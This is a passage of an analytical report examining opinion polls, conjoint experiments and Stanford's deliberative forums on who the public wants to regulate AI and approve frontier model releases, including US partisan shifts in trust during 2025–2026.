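Brazilians slightly preferred companies to government, and South Africans may have too. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to private bodies where states are poorly equipped to manage a complex technology. This explanation is doubtful for South Africa, at least, because *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that about two-thirds or more of South Africans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively. In India, 89% did, yet Indians in the experiment showed no clear preference for government either.

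A likelier explanation is that people in these countries trust their government but trust companies more. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents generally had more confidence in technology companies than in government, especially in India and South Africa. Americans may instead distrust their government but distrust companies more. According to Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. A different survey in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put American trust at 31%, the lowest of any country it covered. Americans still slightly preferred government to companies when they had to choose. So a poll that measures trust in only one body can't show which one people would prefer.

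Trust in a government also depends on who is running it. In spring 2025, with Donald Trump in office, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. Poushter and colleagues found that supporters of the governing party were more trusting in most of the countries they studied. In the conjoint experiment, by contrast, people on the left and right made similar choices, but the phrase "government authorities" did not identify the officials they might have disagreed about.

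The word "international" also doesn't specify which countries would write the rules. In the United States, 13% of people trusted China to regulate AI and 43% trusted the European Union, so an American might welcome rules agreed with the EU but reject the same rules if China had helped to write them. Across Pew's 25 countries in 2025, a median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. In 12 other countries, most of them middle-income, Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) found the most trust in China, at 43%, followed by the United States at 35% and the EU at 34%. Because these are different countries, the figures don't show that trust in China has grown over time, but they suggest that an international regulator's popularity would depend heavily on which powers led it.

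The results are also hard to apply to frontier models, because people's preferences depended on how AI was used. They preferred government to companies as the regulator of AI in policing, but were indifferent between the two for the workplace, and their preference for international regulation was strongest for warfare. Lundgren and Tallberg sensibly suggest that this is because companies already run workplaces and the effects of military AI cross borders. A single frontier model could summarise invoices for an accountant, search footage for the police and help an army select targets. Whoever authorises its release has to decide on all of these uses at once, unless they attach different conditions to each.

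### Choices and majorities

Respondents chose safety over innovation in 61% of direct comparisons, but this doesn't mean that 61% of people prefer safety. The result would be the same if 22% of respondents always chose the safety proposal and the other 78% chose at random. For the preferences for government over companies and for international over national regulation, about 5% of respondents with firm views would be enough to produce the results if the rest chose at random.

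Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) show in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that an AMCE can indicate the opposite of what most people prefer, as in the invented choice between a court and an agency earlier. The measure is still useful because, if two complete plans for AI regulation competed in a referendum, people with strong views about one feature would more often vote on that basis. The AMCE would therefore help a campaigner choose what to put in a plan, but a legislator who wanted to say "most voters want international regulation" would need to ask voters directly.

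An average of zero is just as ambiguous. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) points out that it can occur even when people care. Americans may be indifferent between national and international regulation, or those who prefer one may offset those who prefer the other. Across the seven countries, people who favoured international cooperation even if it meant giving up some sovereignty preferred international regulation, while those who opposed such cooperation had almost no preference. If Americans who favour such cooperation also preferred international regulation, some other Americans must have leaned towards national regulation for the average to be zero.

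Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 people who had a high income, a high level of education and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 who had none of these. The first group's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government 8.6 points stronger. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so the result needs to be replicated. But officials and legislators mostly come from the first group, so they may overestimate how much the rest of the public cares about having a government in charge.

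### Developing rules and deciding on a release

None of the nine comparisons covered who should authorise a deployment. The proposals specified "the actors developing the proposed regulation", which an introduction described as the choice between public regulation and self-regulation. Someone who chose government could equally have wanted a permit for every new model or something like the House FRONTIER Act, a form of government regulation that leaves the first decision to the company.

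Respondents also couldn't choose an independent regulator, a court or a panel of citizens. An independent regulator would probably have done well. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* reports that in a spring 2024 survey, majorities in all 11 countries supported an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom. That question didn't ask people to choose between the authority and alternatives, so it doesn't show whether they would prefer it to a ministry.

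The preference for safety doesn't show what people would want in a particular case either. An American who chose the safety proposal every time might still have wanted Fable 5 restored in June 2026. Participants in the experiment could choose safety without having to accept a lost product, a delay or a dispute about the evidence.

Lundgren and Tallberg argue that people are more likely to trust and comply with regulation that matches public preferences. That is plausible, but they measured preferences rather than perceived legitimacy, since they did not ask respondents whether they would accept a decision they disliked. A conjoint experiment could come closer to measuring legitimacy by naming the deciding bodies in its packages, telling respondents that the body they chose had ruled against their wishes, and asking whether they would accept the ruling.

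## American polls on model releases in 2026

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) polled 1,690 American adults during the suspension of Fable 5, and 81% supported letting the federal government block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. Four months earlier, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). If both polls were accurate and opinion didn't change in between, at least 48% of Americans (81 + 67 − 100) supported giving the government this power while doubting that it would regulate AI effectively.

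### Who asked what

The polls recruited respondents differently. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) used a panel that NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruits by random sampling. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll that drew names at random from a national voter file. Verasight combines people it recruited at random with others it reached through online targeting. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) relies on online panels that people sign up for. The institute has a stake in the answers because, like Americans for Responsible Innovation, it is an advocacy group that favours stricter rules. It publishes every question in full, so readers can easily check the wording.

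Two CBS News articles, *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) and *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), report two surveys by the polling company YouGov. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll, and *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is from Quinnipiac University's polling centre. In the table, text in quotation marks is the pollster's own wording and the rest is paraphrase. The AI Policy Institute's results are in a separate table below.

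| Pollster or sponsor | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 18–19 June 2026, 1,690 adults | Require the most powerful systems to be "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment" | 89% support |
| Verasight | Same | Federal "authority to block the release" of a system "if it is found to pose a risk" | 81% support, 19% oppose |
| Verasight | Same | "Who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" | Government 30%, Anthropic 14%, not familiar enough 56% |
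| Verasight | Same | Who should "generally have the final say" in safety disputes | Government 49%, companies 15%, not sure 35% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026, adults | Confidence in the government "to regulate use of AI effectively" | 67% not too much or none |
| CBS News/YouGov | 13–15 May 2026, 2,064 adults | Will government policy make sure that people use AI appropriately? | Two-thirds: probably or certainly not |
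| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September 2026, 2,051 adults | Who should manage AI | Companies and government together |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | To 20 September 2026, 1,277 adults | Have AI companies gone far enough to prevent serious harm? | 73% worry that they have not |
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September 2026, adults | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 74% not so much or none |
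| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 adults | Which party would handle AI better | Democrats 23%, Republicans 21%, neither 39% |
| Fox News, in Balara | 12–15 December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Who should oversee AI | Tech industry 28%, states 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% |

### Anthropic or the government

Verasight asked respondents whom they trusted in the dispute then going on between Anthropic and the US government. Thirty percent chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Verasight's summary, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), emphasises that twice as many people trusted the government as trusted Anthropic, but most respondents chose neither. This is unsurprising, since only 51% of the sample had heard of Claude.

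Among the 44% who chose, about 68% picked the government and 32% picked Anthropic. The government's lead was especially large among Republicans, at 38% to 9%, but Democrats also trusted it more than they trusted Anthropic, and age made little difference.

The question compares two bodies, so the answers don't show that anyone trusted the government very much. A person who thought both unreliable could still have picked the government because it wasn't selling the product. The question was also about who can tell whether a model is safe, not who should decide whether to release it.

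More people had an opinion about such disputes in general. Almost half agreed that "the government should generally have the final say, even if AI companies disagree". The wording probably didn't help the government, because only the option for companies included an argument in its favour, that they understand the technology better than regulators do. This question comes closest of any in these polls to measuring perceived legitimacy, because it describes a decision that somebody objects to. But the objector is a company, and respondents did not have to imagine losing a tool they used at work.

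Support for the power to block a release (81%) looks much higher than support for the government having the final say (49%), partly because Verasight gave no "not sure" option on the blocking question. Excluding people who were unsure, 77% wanted the government to have the final say, though the unsure might have split differently if Verasight had pressed them.

The question about blocking releases also presents the risk as established. Every powerful model poses some risk, but the question doesn't specify how serious the risk is or who established it. Anthropic and the Commerce Department disagreed about this in June.

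### Changing the alternatives

The AI Policy Institute gave likely voters pairs of policies and asked which they preferred. One policy would ban building any AI system more powerful than existing ones until research proved such systems safe. Another would require companies to build in safeguards against extreme risks, such as the use of AI to create bioweapons.

| Choice offered in June 2026 | First option | Second option | Not sure |
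|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Temporary ban, or mandatory safeguards | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Mandatory safeguards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Required government review before release, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| Government-led safety standards, or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |

Nearly two-thirds of voters chose the ban over no regulation, but only about a fifth chose it over safeguards. The description of the ban hardly changed, so almost all of the 42-point drop must come from the change in the alternative. The answers are consistent, since someone who ranks safeguards first, a ban second and no regulation last would give both. But a campaigner could truthfully publish either figure alone, and readers would get opposite ideas of whether Americans want a ban depending on which they saw. To its credit, the AI Policy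 Institute published both. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a similar result for local data centres. Support for keeping them out fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included rules for the AI inside them.

The 65% support for required review is the most relevant result for model releases, but it probably overstates how settled that preference is. Just before choosing, respondents had answered two questions about testing, one of which listed cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. Support was only 50% among voters aged 18 to 34, and the institute did not offer an independent evaluator or a court as an alternative to the government.

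Voters may also care who does the testing. When the institute asked about government experts testing models before release, 59% were in favour, but 71% supported a bill requiring companies to conduct safety tests. Both questions mentioned the objection that government might gain too much influence. Perhaps some people want compulsory testing, but not by officials. However, the second question also mentioned adversaries exploiting unsafe American technology, so the choice of tester may not explain the whole 12-point difference.

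The majority who favour government split their answers when a poll lists several government bodies. In the December Fox News poll, the technology industry was the most common choice, at 28%, but 61% of voters chose the states, Congress or the president, including 35% who chose one of the two federal answers. The result could therefore be reported as a preference for either industry or government. In May, Fox News (2026) asked instead how much responsibility each body should have. 54% of voters wanted the technology industry to have a great deal, 51% wanted this for the federal government and 39% for state governments. These figures total 144%, so many people wanted at least two bodies to share the job.

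Offering fewer options can also produce a clear winner. States came slightly ahead of Congress in the December poll, but when the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether federal or state government should take the lead, 52% chose federal and 15% chose state. A third were not sure (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

At the other extreme, Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports on an August 2026 survey that offered several possible monitors and found no consensus. The most common first choice, with 23%, was a federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves new medicines. This was the option closest to a licensing system. An industry coalition had 18%, and an international board of industry experts had 13%. (Just Capital attributes the 23% to daily AI users, but 29% of those users chose the industry coalition, so the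 23% must be for all adults.)

Answers also depend on which drawback of regulation a question mentions. Quinnipiac found that 86% of people supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In March, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked registered voters which was the bigger risk: light regulation, or strict government regulation that might let a country like China take the lead in AI. Only 43% said light regulation, 33% said strict regulation and 23% were not sure.

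The mention of China probably wasn't the only thing that weakened support. In the December Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. That choice was between caution and speed, whereas in the March question, government regulation was the reason for falling behind.

Naming a politician can also change support for a proposal. Verasight told a random half of its sample that Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, had proposed making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund. The other respondents read the same proposal attributed to an unnamed senator. Naming Sanders reduced support from 69% to 64% overall, and from 59% to 48% among Republicans. The question about blocking releases mentioned only "the federal government", and support among Democrats might well have been lower if Verasight had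 named the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick.

### Wanting the power and doubting the government

Wording can't explain the whole puzzle, because one survey found the same pattern within a single sample. In late 2025, YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic. Of these, 71% wanted the government to be involved in the development and regulation of AI, but only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about it (Anthropic, 2026). At least 51% therefore wanted government involvement without trusting the federal government. Some of them may have been thinking of state and local government, but only 19% trusted it, so at least 32% wanted government involvement and trusted neither. Anthropic has an interest in the subject, but the results were unfavourable to AI companies, which came last in trust at 15%.

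People may distrust companies more. Quinnipiac and Reuters/Ipsos both found that about three-quarters of Americans were wary of AI companies or their leaders. In a Verasight poll, 43% thought the regulations that AI companies have proposed were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

But Pew's results don't fit this explanation well. In February, 59% of people had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate it. Both Democrats and Republicans doubted the government more. These are different tasks, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that people see the government as more reliable than the companies.

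People can also want outside oversight without thinking that the overseer would do the job better. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) found that nearly seven in ten likely voters in Georgia wanted the government to do more to regulate AI rather than leave companies to regulate themselves. One of them, a nurse named Alvanetta Alexander, said that companies largely regulate "toward their own interest" and that she wanted oversight by the government or a third party.

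Another possibility is that people think an unreliable power to block releases is better than none. A voter who expects officials to block five harmless models for every dangerous one could still support the power if a dangerous release would do more than five times as much harm as a needless delay. Many Americans do seem to think delay does little harm. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said that slowing AI development would be good and 13% that it would be bad. When Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. However, none of the pollsters asked how many harmless models people would be willing to see blocked.

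The best-supported explanation is that many people doubt the government's willingness to act. In May, CBS News asked people to predict whether government policy would make sure that people use AI appropriately, and 47% thought it probably would not and 20% that it certainly would not (CBS News, 2026). In the Annenberg survey of June and July, 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and only 8% thought it had done too much. People who think officials are too passive have good reason to want them to block dangerous systems and also to lack confidence in them.

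Pew's question can't distinguish this complaint from the others, because a government could fail to regulate "effectively" by doing nothing, by doing too much or by misunderstanding the technology. The remedy for the first failure is a duty to act, for the second limits on the power, and for the third better testers. Pollsters could tell the complaints apart by asking people who lack confidence in the government what they expect it to get wrong.

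Finally, some respondents may have imagined experts using the power to block releases. In Anthropic's survey, 43% trusted independent experts to make decisions about AI, more than twice the share for any level of government. Verasight found slightly more support for review by independent evaluators than for a federal power to block. These results suggest that involving evaluators could make a government decision more acceptable, but neither survey covered what should happen if the two disagreed.

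### When the parties change places

National confidence in government has been fairly steady, but confidence among each party's supporters has changed. Pew asked the same questions in 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and in February 2026, under Donald Trump. The table shows the share of each party's supporters, including people who lean towards it, who have little or no confidence.

| | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
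|---|---|---|---|
| Government to regulate AI effectively, 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| Government to regulate AI effectively, 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly, 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly, 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

In 2024 Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to doubt the government, but by 2026 they were 13 points less likely. Fox News (2026) found in January that 63% of voters lacked confidence in federal regulation of AI, almost the same share as in 2023. Supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were among the few groups in which a majority (57%) had confidence.

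The change of president is the obvious cause, but may not be the only one. Democrats and Republicans also moved apart in their views of companies, which the change of president does not directly explain. Democrats may have come to see the industry and the administration as allies, or become more worried about AI in general. In a September AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans.

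Support for the power to block releases shows no such division. In June, 83% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans favoured it, and 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans wanted the government to have the final say. Verasight's and Pew's figures together imply that at least 57% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans supported the power while doubting the government's ability to regulate. Democrats were willing to give the power to a Trump administration, which suggests that many of them were judging the office separately from the person in charge. But Verasight has no equivalent figure from the Biden years, so we don't know whether Republicans supported the power as strongly then.

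Questions about the government's record divide the parties more. In the Annenberg survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said it had done too little. In Georgia, 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted it to do more. Democrats can easily read such questions as being about Trump. In September, only 31% of Americans approved of his handling of AI.

Most people would not be reassured if the other party took over, either. AP-NORC found that 39% of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI well. Even among Democrats and Republicans, only about half thought their own party was better equipped, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. In an April poll by Fox News (2026), by contrast, 51% of voters chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, and 84% of Republicans chose their own party. The gap probably comes mostly from AP-NORC's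 "neither" option, which let people say they distrusted both parties, while people with the same view in the Fox News poll were counted as favouring one.

This is a problem for any authority meant to outlast one administration. The president can dismiss the Commerce Secretary at any time. If Pew's pattern continues, a Democratic victory in 2028 would raise Democrats' confidence in the Secretary's decisions and lower Republicans', even if officials applied the same test to the same models. Users who lost access to a product could then call the decision partisan, and about half the country would be inclined to believe them. A partial test will come sooner. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) notes that the Democrats take over the Senate in January. If Democrats' confidence stays low through 2027, that would suggest it depends much more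 on who controls the White House than on who controls Congress.

In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, 64% of voters supported establishing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing office, in law so that a future president could not simply abolish it, and 17% were opposed. Support was similar among Democrats (67%) and Republicans (66%).

But a law that only kept the center open would not make it independent. By November the center had a new name, no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, and it had stopped publishing its research. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cites two former officials who said that the White House had recently become involved in the center's work and that its officials were now expected to report informally to an office there. The institute didn't ask voters whether they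 wanted the testers to be free of the president's control.

The center would also have to persuade people who doubt official information to accept its findings. Less than half of Americans trust information from government agencies, according to AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), and trust has fallen across a range of major issues since 2024. If the center tells the Secretary that a model is dangerous and publishes nothing, supporters of the other party will have little to go on except the Secretary's word.

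## Stanford's deliberative polls on AI rules and AI agents

More than half of the Americans in Verasight's June 2026 poll didn't know enough about the Fable 5 dispute to take a side. A deliberative poll gives people like these a briefing and time for debate. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab organised three such polls on AI in October and November 2025. One covered the rules in a Colorado law, one covered AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as booking and paying for a trip), and one covered glasses with a built-in AI assistant.

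None of the three polls was about who should authorise the release of a frontier model. The poll on glasses came closest, because participants rated who should decide how people use a product. American participants learned a fair amount and turned against having no rules, but their opinion of government as the decision-maker hardly changed.

### From a panel of volunteers to a second questionnaire

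*Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) reports that James Fishkin, who directs the Stanford lab, began developing the method in the late 1980s and held the first deliberative poll in Britain in 1994. Discussion sometimes changes minds a great deal. At a 2019 event in Dallas, 523 Americans debated subjects such as immigration and health care. Support for making undocumented immigrants return home fell from 79% to 40% among Republicans, and support for giving every newborn a government-funded bond fell from 62% to 21% among Democrats. Bzdek presumably picked the most dramatic results.

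According to *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, such a poll is meant to show what the entire public would think under good conditions. How well it does this depends on who turns up. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail the recruitment for an event on how chatbots should behave, which Stanford ran with Meta, Facebook's owner, in October 2023.

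In the United States, the polling company YouGov interviewed 4,082 adults from a panel that people sign up for. It asked whether they would like to join a series of online discussions, and 1,357 said yes. The organisers invited 968 of them to the discussions and put the other 389 in a control group that would only fill in questionnaires.

The invited volunteers could read or watch briefing materials, vetted by an advisory committee, that gave arguments for and against each proposal. Over a weekend they alternated between small-group video discussions and sessions with experts who disagreed with one another. Software moderated the small groups by managing the queue of speakers, prompting people who had said nothing, intervening when someone was uncivil and moving the group on to the next proposal. It also helped each group agree on questions for the experts. Afterwards participants and controls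 rated the proposals again, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

Of the 968 people invited, 393 took part. A third of those interviewed had volunteered and two-fifths of the invited volunteers came, so about one American in seven was both willing and able to attend. YouGov weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, but weighting can't correct for differences between people who would spend a weekend discussing chatbots and people who wouldn't. The control group can't correct for them either, because its members had also volunteered. Comparing the volunteers with the two-thirds who declined would be a better test.

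Dropouts are a separate problem. In the American poll, 61% of the control group completed the second questionnaire, compared with 41% of those invited to the event, so the two groups may have lost different sorts of people. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* describes a forum where only 271 of the 570 people in its two groups completed the second questionnaire.

### What the control group is for

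Written out in full, the estimate of the event's effect is:

effect = (participants' rating after − participants' rating before) − (controls' rating after − controls' rating before)

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that would have happened without the event, such as a news scandal changing people's minds or the first questionnaire prompting them to think. The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have moved by the same amount, which is more plausible if they started with similar views. The 2023 American groups differed significantly at the start on only one proposal, while German participants and controls differed on 13 of 36. For example, before any discussion, German controls gave an average of 4.8 on whether informed users should be free to have romantic relationships with chatbots, and participants gave 3.8.

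In its forum on AI glasses, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) asked 319 Americans whether workplaces and schools should decide how people use the glasses there. The average rating rose by 1.30, from 6.53 to 7.83. If the control group's rating rose by 0.10, the effect of the event was 1.20.

That 0.10 is invented, because readers have to guess how much the controls' answers changed. The lab surveyed the controls before and after the event, but its report compares them with the participants only beforehand. The guess hardly matters for this item, since the controls had no obvious reason to move by more than a point. It does matter for smaller changes, such as the 0.62 rise in participants' support for letting companies decide at work. If the controls' support rose by only 0.2, the remaining 0.4 could easily be chance.

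### Colorado's rules for automated decisions

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes the October poll, in which 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals from Colorado's consumer AI act. The control groups had 273 and 67 people, respectively. The act covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, for instance in hiring, health care and housing. The poll was not about generative models such as Claude.

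The agenda included how to divide legal responsibility between developers, who build a system, and deployers, the organisations that use it. Under the original act, according to a summary from the New Mexico Legislature, a developer had 90 days to warn others who built or used its system after discovering that it had probably caused discrimination. A deployer had 90 days to report discrimination to the state's attorney general and had to assess the system's impact every year. Breaking these rules counted as an unfair trade practice.

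Companies would therefore have examined their own systems and reported to the state mostly after something had gone wrong. None of these duties would have required them to get permission before deploying a system. A participant could have supported every duty and still opposed requiring advance approval for a hiring algorithm, or could have thought the duties useless without an outside auditor.

The lab's web page describes the poll's design, and the ratings are in a separate final report. The Colorado group's small size limits what it can show. Even with a perfectly random sample of 52 people, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The gap between the 52 participants and 67 controls has a margin of about 18 points, compared with about 9 for the national groups. Comparing people with their own earlier answers narrows these margins if most people answer consistently,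 but a moderate effect specific to Coloradans would still be very hard to detect.

Colorado has since rewritten the act. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, But the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that the new version drops the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and relies on the state's existing discrimination laws instead. Deployers no longer have to complete a lengthy impact assessment or run a detailed risk management policy. The duties the participants considered were therefore dropped less than a year later. Legislators could still learn from the participants' ratings whether an informed public would have kept those duties, which is arguably more useful than another poll on whether AI needs regulation.

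### What people would let AI agents do

Meta had been holding these events, which it calls Community Forums, for several years. According to Democracy Technologies, it worked with the Stanford lab on a 2022 forum about bullying and harassment in virtual worlds. They then worked together on the 2023 chatbot forum, which had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States.

A forum on AI agents followed in October 2024, with about 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey and about 1,000 controls. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants wanted to actively choose what an agent remembered about them, instead of having a default setting or being asked only once. They were less comfortable with agents that completed tasks without keeping them informed.

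The November 2025 poll was also about agents, but it involved several companies: Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. It had 503 participants from the United States and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or had to get their approval before finalising an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They also preferred agents that adapt to their culture, provided the agents ask about it rather than infer it from their language or location.

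A final approval rule lets the user decide whether an agent takes each action. It could stop an agent from buying the wrong flight, but it doesn't settle whether the agent was safe enough to sell. It may also give the user little control, because someone who has approved forty harmless steps will probably approve the next one without reading it. The company can then point out that the customer agreed.

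It matters whom participants would hold responsible for an expensive mistake that the user had approved, but Stanford's and Meta's summaries contain no finding on this. They show that participants wanted a veto, but not that they would accept the blame for failing to use it. A company might find a veto much cheaper to offer than compensation.

Academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. One of the non-profits, the Collective Intelligence Project, had also advised the group of companies behind the forum, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. A reviewer with no part in setting up the event would have been more reassuring, though the overlap doesn't mean the materials were slanted.

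### Who should decide how people use AI glasses

Meta's other forum that month was on AI glasses, which Meta sells. One guiding question in the *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* (2026) was who should decide the rules or norms for the technology. Participants in the United States and India rated several possible decision-makers separately for public places, for workplaces and schools, and for private settings such as the home.

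The table gives the percentage who supported each one before and after the event. A dagger marks a change in the average rating that is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Who should decide | United States, 319 people | India, 261 people |
|---|---|---|
| **In public:** people themselves | 59% → 68% | 73% → 71% † |
| Governments | 32% → 39% | 65% → 74% † |
| Companies | 23% → 24% | 58% → 53% |
| The AI assistant in the glasses | 22% → 20% | 62% → 50% † |
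| No rules | 36% → 24% † | 42% → 37% † |
| **At work or school:** the workplace or school | 63% → 80% † | 75% → 80% |
| People themselves | 47% → 49% | 69% → 61% † |
| Governments | 30% → 36% | 66% → 71% |
| Companies | 23% → 34% † | 49% → 56% |
| **In private:** people themselves | 70% → 84% † | 75% → 79% |
| Governments | 15% → 15% | 53% → 47% |

Americans mostly gave the decision to whoever is in charge of the place, so workplaces and schools would decide on their own premises and people would decide for themselves at home. As in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, preferences that depend on the setting offer little help with a frontier model, which people use in all these settings at once.

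Support among Americans for governments setting the rules for public places seems to have risen by seven points. Nearly all of that rise could come from people who had no opinion at first, because the share without one fell from 11% to 3%. Among those with an opinion, support rose from 35% to 40%, and the average rating rose by only 0.2, well within the range of chance. The forum also asked a version of the question set in a future where AI glasses are common. Americans' rating of governments did not change by a statistically significant amount in any of the four settings. In the discussions, participants doubted the government's motives and competence, and wondered how it could enforce such rules.

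In Verasight's June 2026 poll, 81% of Americans wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky AI system, while only 39% here wanted governments to decide how people use AI glasses in public. These results are compatible, because someone can want the government to stop dangerous products without wanting it to tell people what they may do with their own glasses.

Americans also became much less willing to have no rules, although two-thirds wanted people to decide for themselves in public "based on social norms and expectations". They seem to have counted those norms as rules. The rise in support for companies at work is also ambiguous, because some participants may have taken "companies" to mean employers rather than the makers of the glasses.

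Indian participants thought far better of government than Americans did. One called it the "strongest authority" on public affairs (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). Indian support for governments deciding in public rose to 74%, and the average rating rose from 6.5 to 7.0. The discussions did not narrow the gap between the two countries on this item, which was 33 points before and 35 afterwards.

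However, Indian participants supported nearly every possible decider. After the discussions, 74% wanted governments to decide the rules for public places and 71% wanted people to decide for themselves, so at least 45% supported both. Half were also willing to let the AI assistant decide. Since participants rated each decider separately, the figures don't show whom they would choose if two of them disagreed. When Lundgren and Tallberg had Indians choose between regulation developed by government and by companies, they found no clear preference. The forum's 21-point lead for government over companies is hard to reconcile with that, unless Indians see rules for public places as a special case or the discussions attracted people who trust the government more.

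### What else changed

Participants learned AI terms more readily than how AI models work. After the event, 79% of the Americans could pick out an accurate description of frontier AI, up from 51%. The share who knew what a hallucination is (a falsehood that an AI model presents as fact) rose from 38% to 55%. Only 47% knew how AI models learn, up from 40%, and just 13% could answer a question about the data that language models use, which was no real improvement. That question may have been a poor one, because random guessing among its four options would do better. Indian participants gained less, improving significantly on frontier AI and hallucinations but not on the other three questions.

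People can have a sensible view on whether a company or a court should have the last word without knowing how a model learns, but they might well need to know that to judge whether a company's safety tests were good enough. NASA's citizen forums on asteroids took on technical choices of that sort.

Participants also became more optimistic about AI. The share who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose in all ten national deliberations where the lab measured it between 2023 and 2025, by between 1 point in South Africa and 12 in Turkey. Among Americans it rose from 50% to 54% in 2023 and from 38% to 47% in 2025. These figures are changes among participants, without subtracting changes in the control groups. Some of the increase may come from trying AI products, since the share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 60% to 71% in the 2023 forum.

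Meta was a sponsor, so it is fair to ask whether the nine-point rise shows that these events work partly as publicity. If they do, the effect doesn't seem to extend to views on who should have authority. In the 2025 glasses forum, participants grew more positive about AI, but American support for letting companies decide about public use stayed at about 24%. The lab didn't ask directly about trust in companies or in government, so those ratings are the closest available measure.

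The forums had mixed effects on differences between groups. Urban, suburban and rural Americans differed significantly on ten proposals before the glasses forum and on two afterwards. People with different levels of education differed significantly on one proposal before and seven afterwards. That increase may not mean much, because only about 4% of participants, roughly 14 people, hadn't finished high school. In the 2023 chatbot forum, people who had used chatbots and people who hadn't generally moved closer together.

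The American report compares participants by gender, age, education and place of residence, but not by political party, which would be the most useful comparison. In Dallas, the two parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals that had divided them most. If discussion also brought the parties closer on who should control AI, it might reduce the partisan swings in confidence that Pew found after the change of president.

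The glasses forum was valuable to 87% of American participants and 93% of Indian participants. But 20% of the Americans and 51% of the Indians agreed that the discussion platform had sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. They may only have meant that the software prompted them to consider the other side, as it is designed to do. Indian participants also agreed with most statements put to them. Even so, half is a large share, and the lab should find out what participants had noticed before more organisers hand over moderation to software.

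### Who writes the proposals

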